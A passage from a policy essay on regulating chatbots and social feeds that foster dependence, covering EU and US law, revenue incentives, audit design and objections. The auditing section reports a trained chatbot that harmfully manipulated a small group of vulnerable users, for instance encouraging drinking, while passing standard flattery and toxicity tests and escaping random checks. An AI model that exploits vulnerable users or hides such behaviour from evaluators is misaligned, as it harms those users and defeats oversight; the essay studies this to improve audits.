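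Regulators would therefore have to consider effects as well as objectives. The EU's AI Act already does this in its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, which has applied since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation and distort their behavior in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, whether or not the company intended it. A chatbot that had learned on its own to exploit people could therefore be covered. But the ban doesn't list loneliness or addiction, so a lonely adult would have to fit into one of the listed groups to be protected.

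The Digital Fairness Act could reach further. It would make clear that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). A company could then break the rules by manipulating how long users stay, even if those users pay nothing. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

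The conflict of interest also depends on how the company earns money. If a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and each hour of use costs the provider 10 cents, the provider keeps $18 from a subscriber who chats for 20 hours and $10 from one who chats for 100. It wants subscribers to renew, but extra hours help it only if they make renewal more likely. If the provider sells advertising instead, longer conversations can bring in more money. So a duty to look for such conflicts, like the one in the SEC's withdrawn proposal, would suit chatbot companies better than a list of banned objectives.

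### What an auditor would have to test

California's new law requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit. A sportsbook auditor could compare promotions with betting records and survey customers using the Problem Gambling Severity Index. There is no comparable standard test for dependence on chatbots, and an auditor could easily miss harm to a small group.

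In the experiment with 2% vulnerable users, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Random checks would also usually miss the harmful conversations. Suppose 1% of conversations are about personal problems, 2% of those come from vulnerable users, and the chatbot responds harmfully to half of these. One conversation in 10,000 would be harmful, and an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing one.

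A better method is to write each test conversation twice, changing only the details that suggest the user is vulnerable. If the chatbot gives good advice to one user and encourages the other to drink, the auditor needs only a few dozen pairs to see the pattern. Williams and colleagues used a similar comparison to illustrate their results. They also warn that auditors may need conversations like those the company trained on, because other test questions may not trigger the behavior. An audit without access to training data could therefore miss the behavior.

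Auditors should also check whether manipulative replies change what people do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measures how often a model tries to manipulate people separately from how well those attempts work. A model that rarely manipulates but is very persuasive may be more dangerous than one that often flatters people to no effect.

### Objections to carrying the safeguards over

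Gambling less almost always reduces a person's losses, but spending less time with a chatbot or feed can leave people worse off, for example by depriving them of a tutor or contact with friends. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, objects to age checks and blanket bans for this reason and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. This argument is strong against limiting everyone's use but weaker against stopping notifications to someone who shows signs of dependence, since that person can still open the app.

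Privacy is a bigger obstacle for chatbots and social feeds than for gambling apps. To find people at risk, a company has to analyze conversations that may cover their health, sex lives or marriages, and to protect minors it has to know which users are minors. Colorado and Georgia require providers to make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages. Safeguards that apply to everyone, such as no unsolicited messages at night, avoid both problems, and regulators should generally try them first.

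Free expression also matters more, because feeds and chatbots deliver speech. California will require social media companies either to remove "addictive" features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or to bar those users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation urged a veto, arguing that the law defines such features so broadly that it amounts to a ban and would cut young people off from essential information. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of posts as protected expression, but left open whether that protection covers feeds that respond solely to users' behavior. Rules on notifications and autoplay should be easier to defend than rules on what a chatbot may say.

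The hardest problem is the lack of an agreed measure of harm. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that the Digital Fairness Act and a companion proposal, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Patrick Grady of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, calls the category "made-up" because social media addiction is not a recognized disorder and heavy use is not the same as addiction (ITIF, 2026). The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, but this figure includes the value of lost time, which is hard to price when people chose to spend it.

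Regulators can measure lost sleep, unwanted spending or failed attempts to cut down on chatbot use without a diagnosis, though Grady is right that they can't yet count people addicted to chatbots as they count problem gamblers. A provider could randomly give half of its consenting new adult users a chatbot trained without thumbs-up ratings, then ask both groups about these problems three months later. Researchers would need about 6,700 completed questionnaires from each group to detect a fall from 5% to 4% in the share who had tried and failed to cut down.
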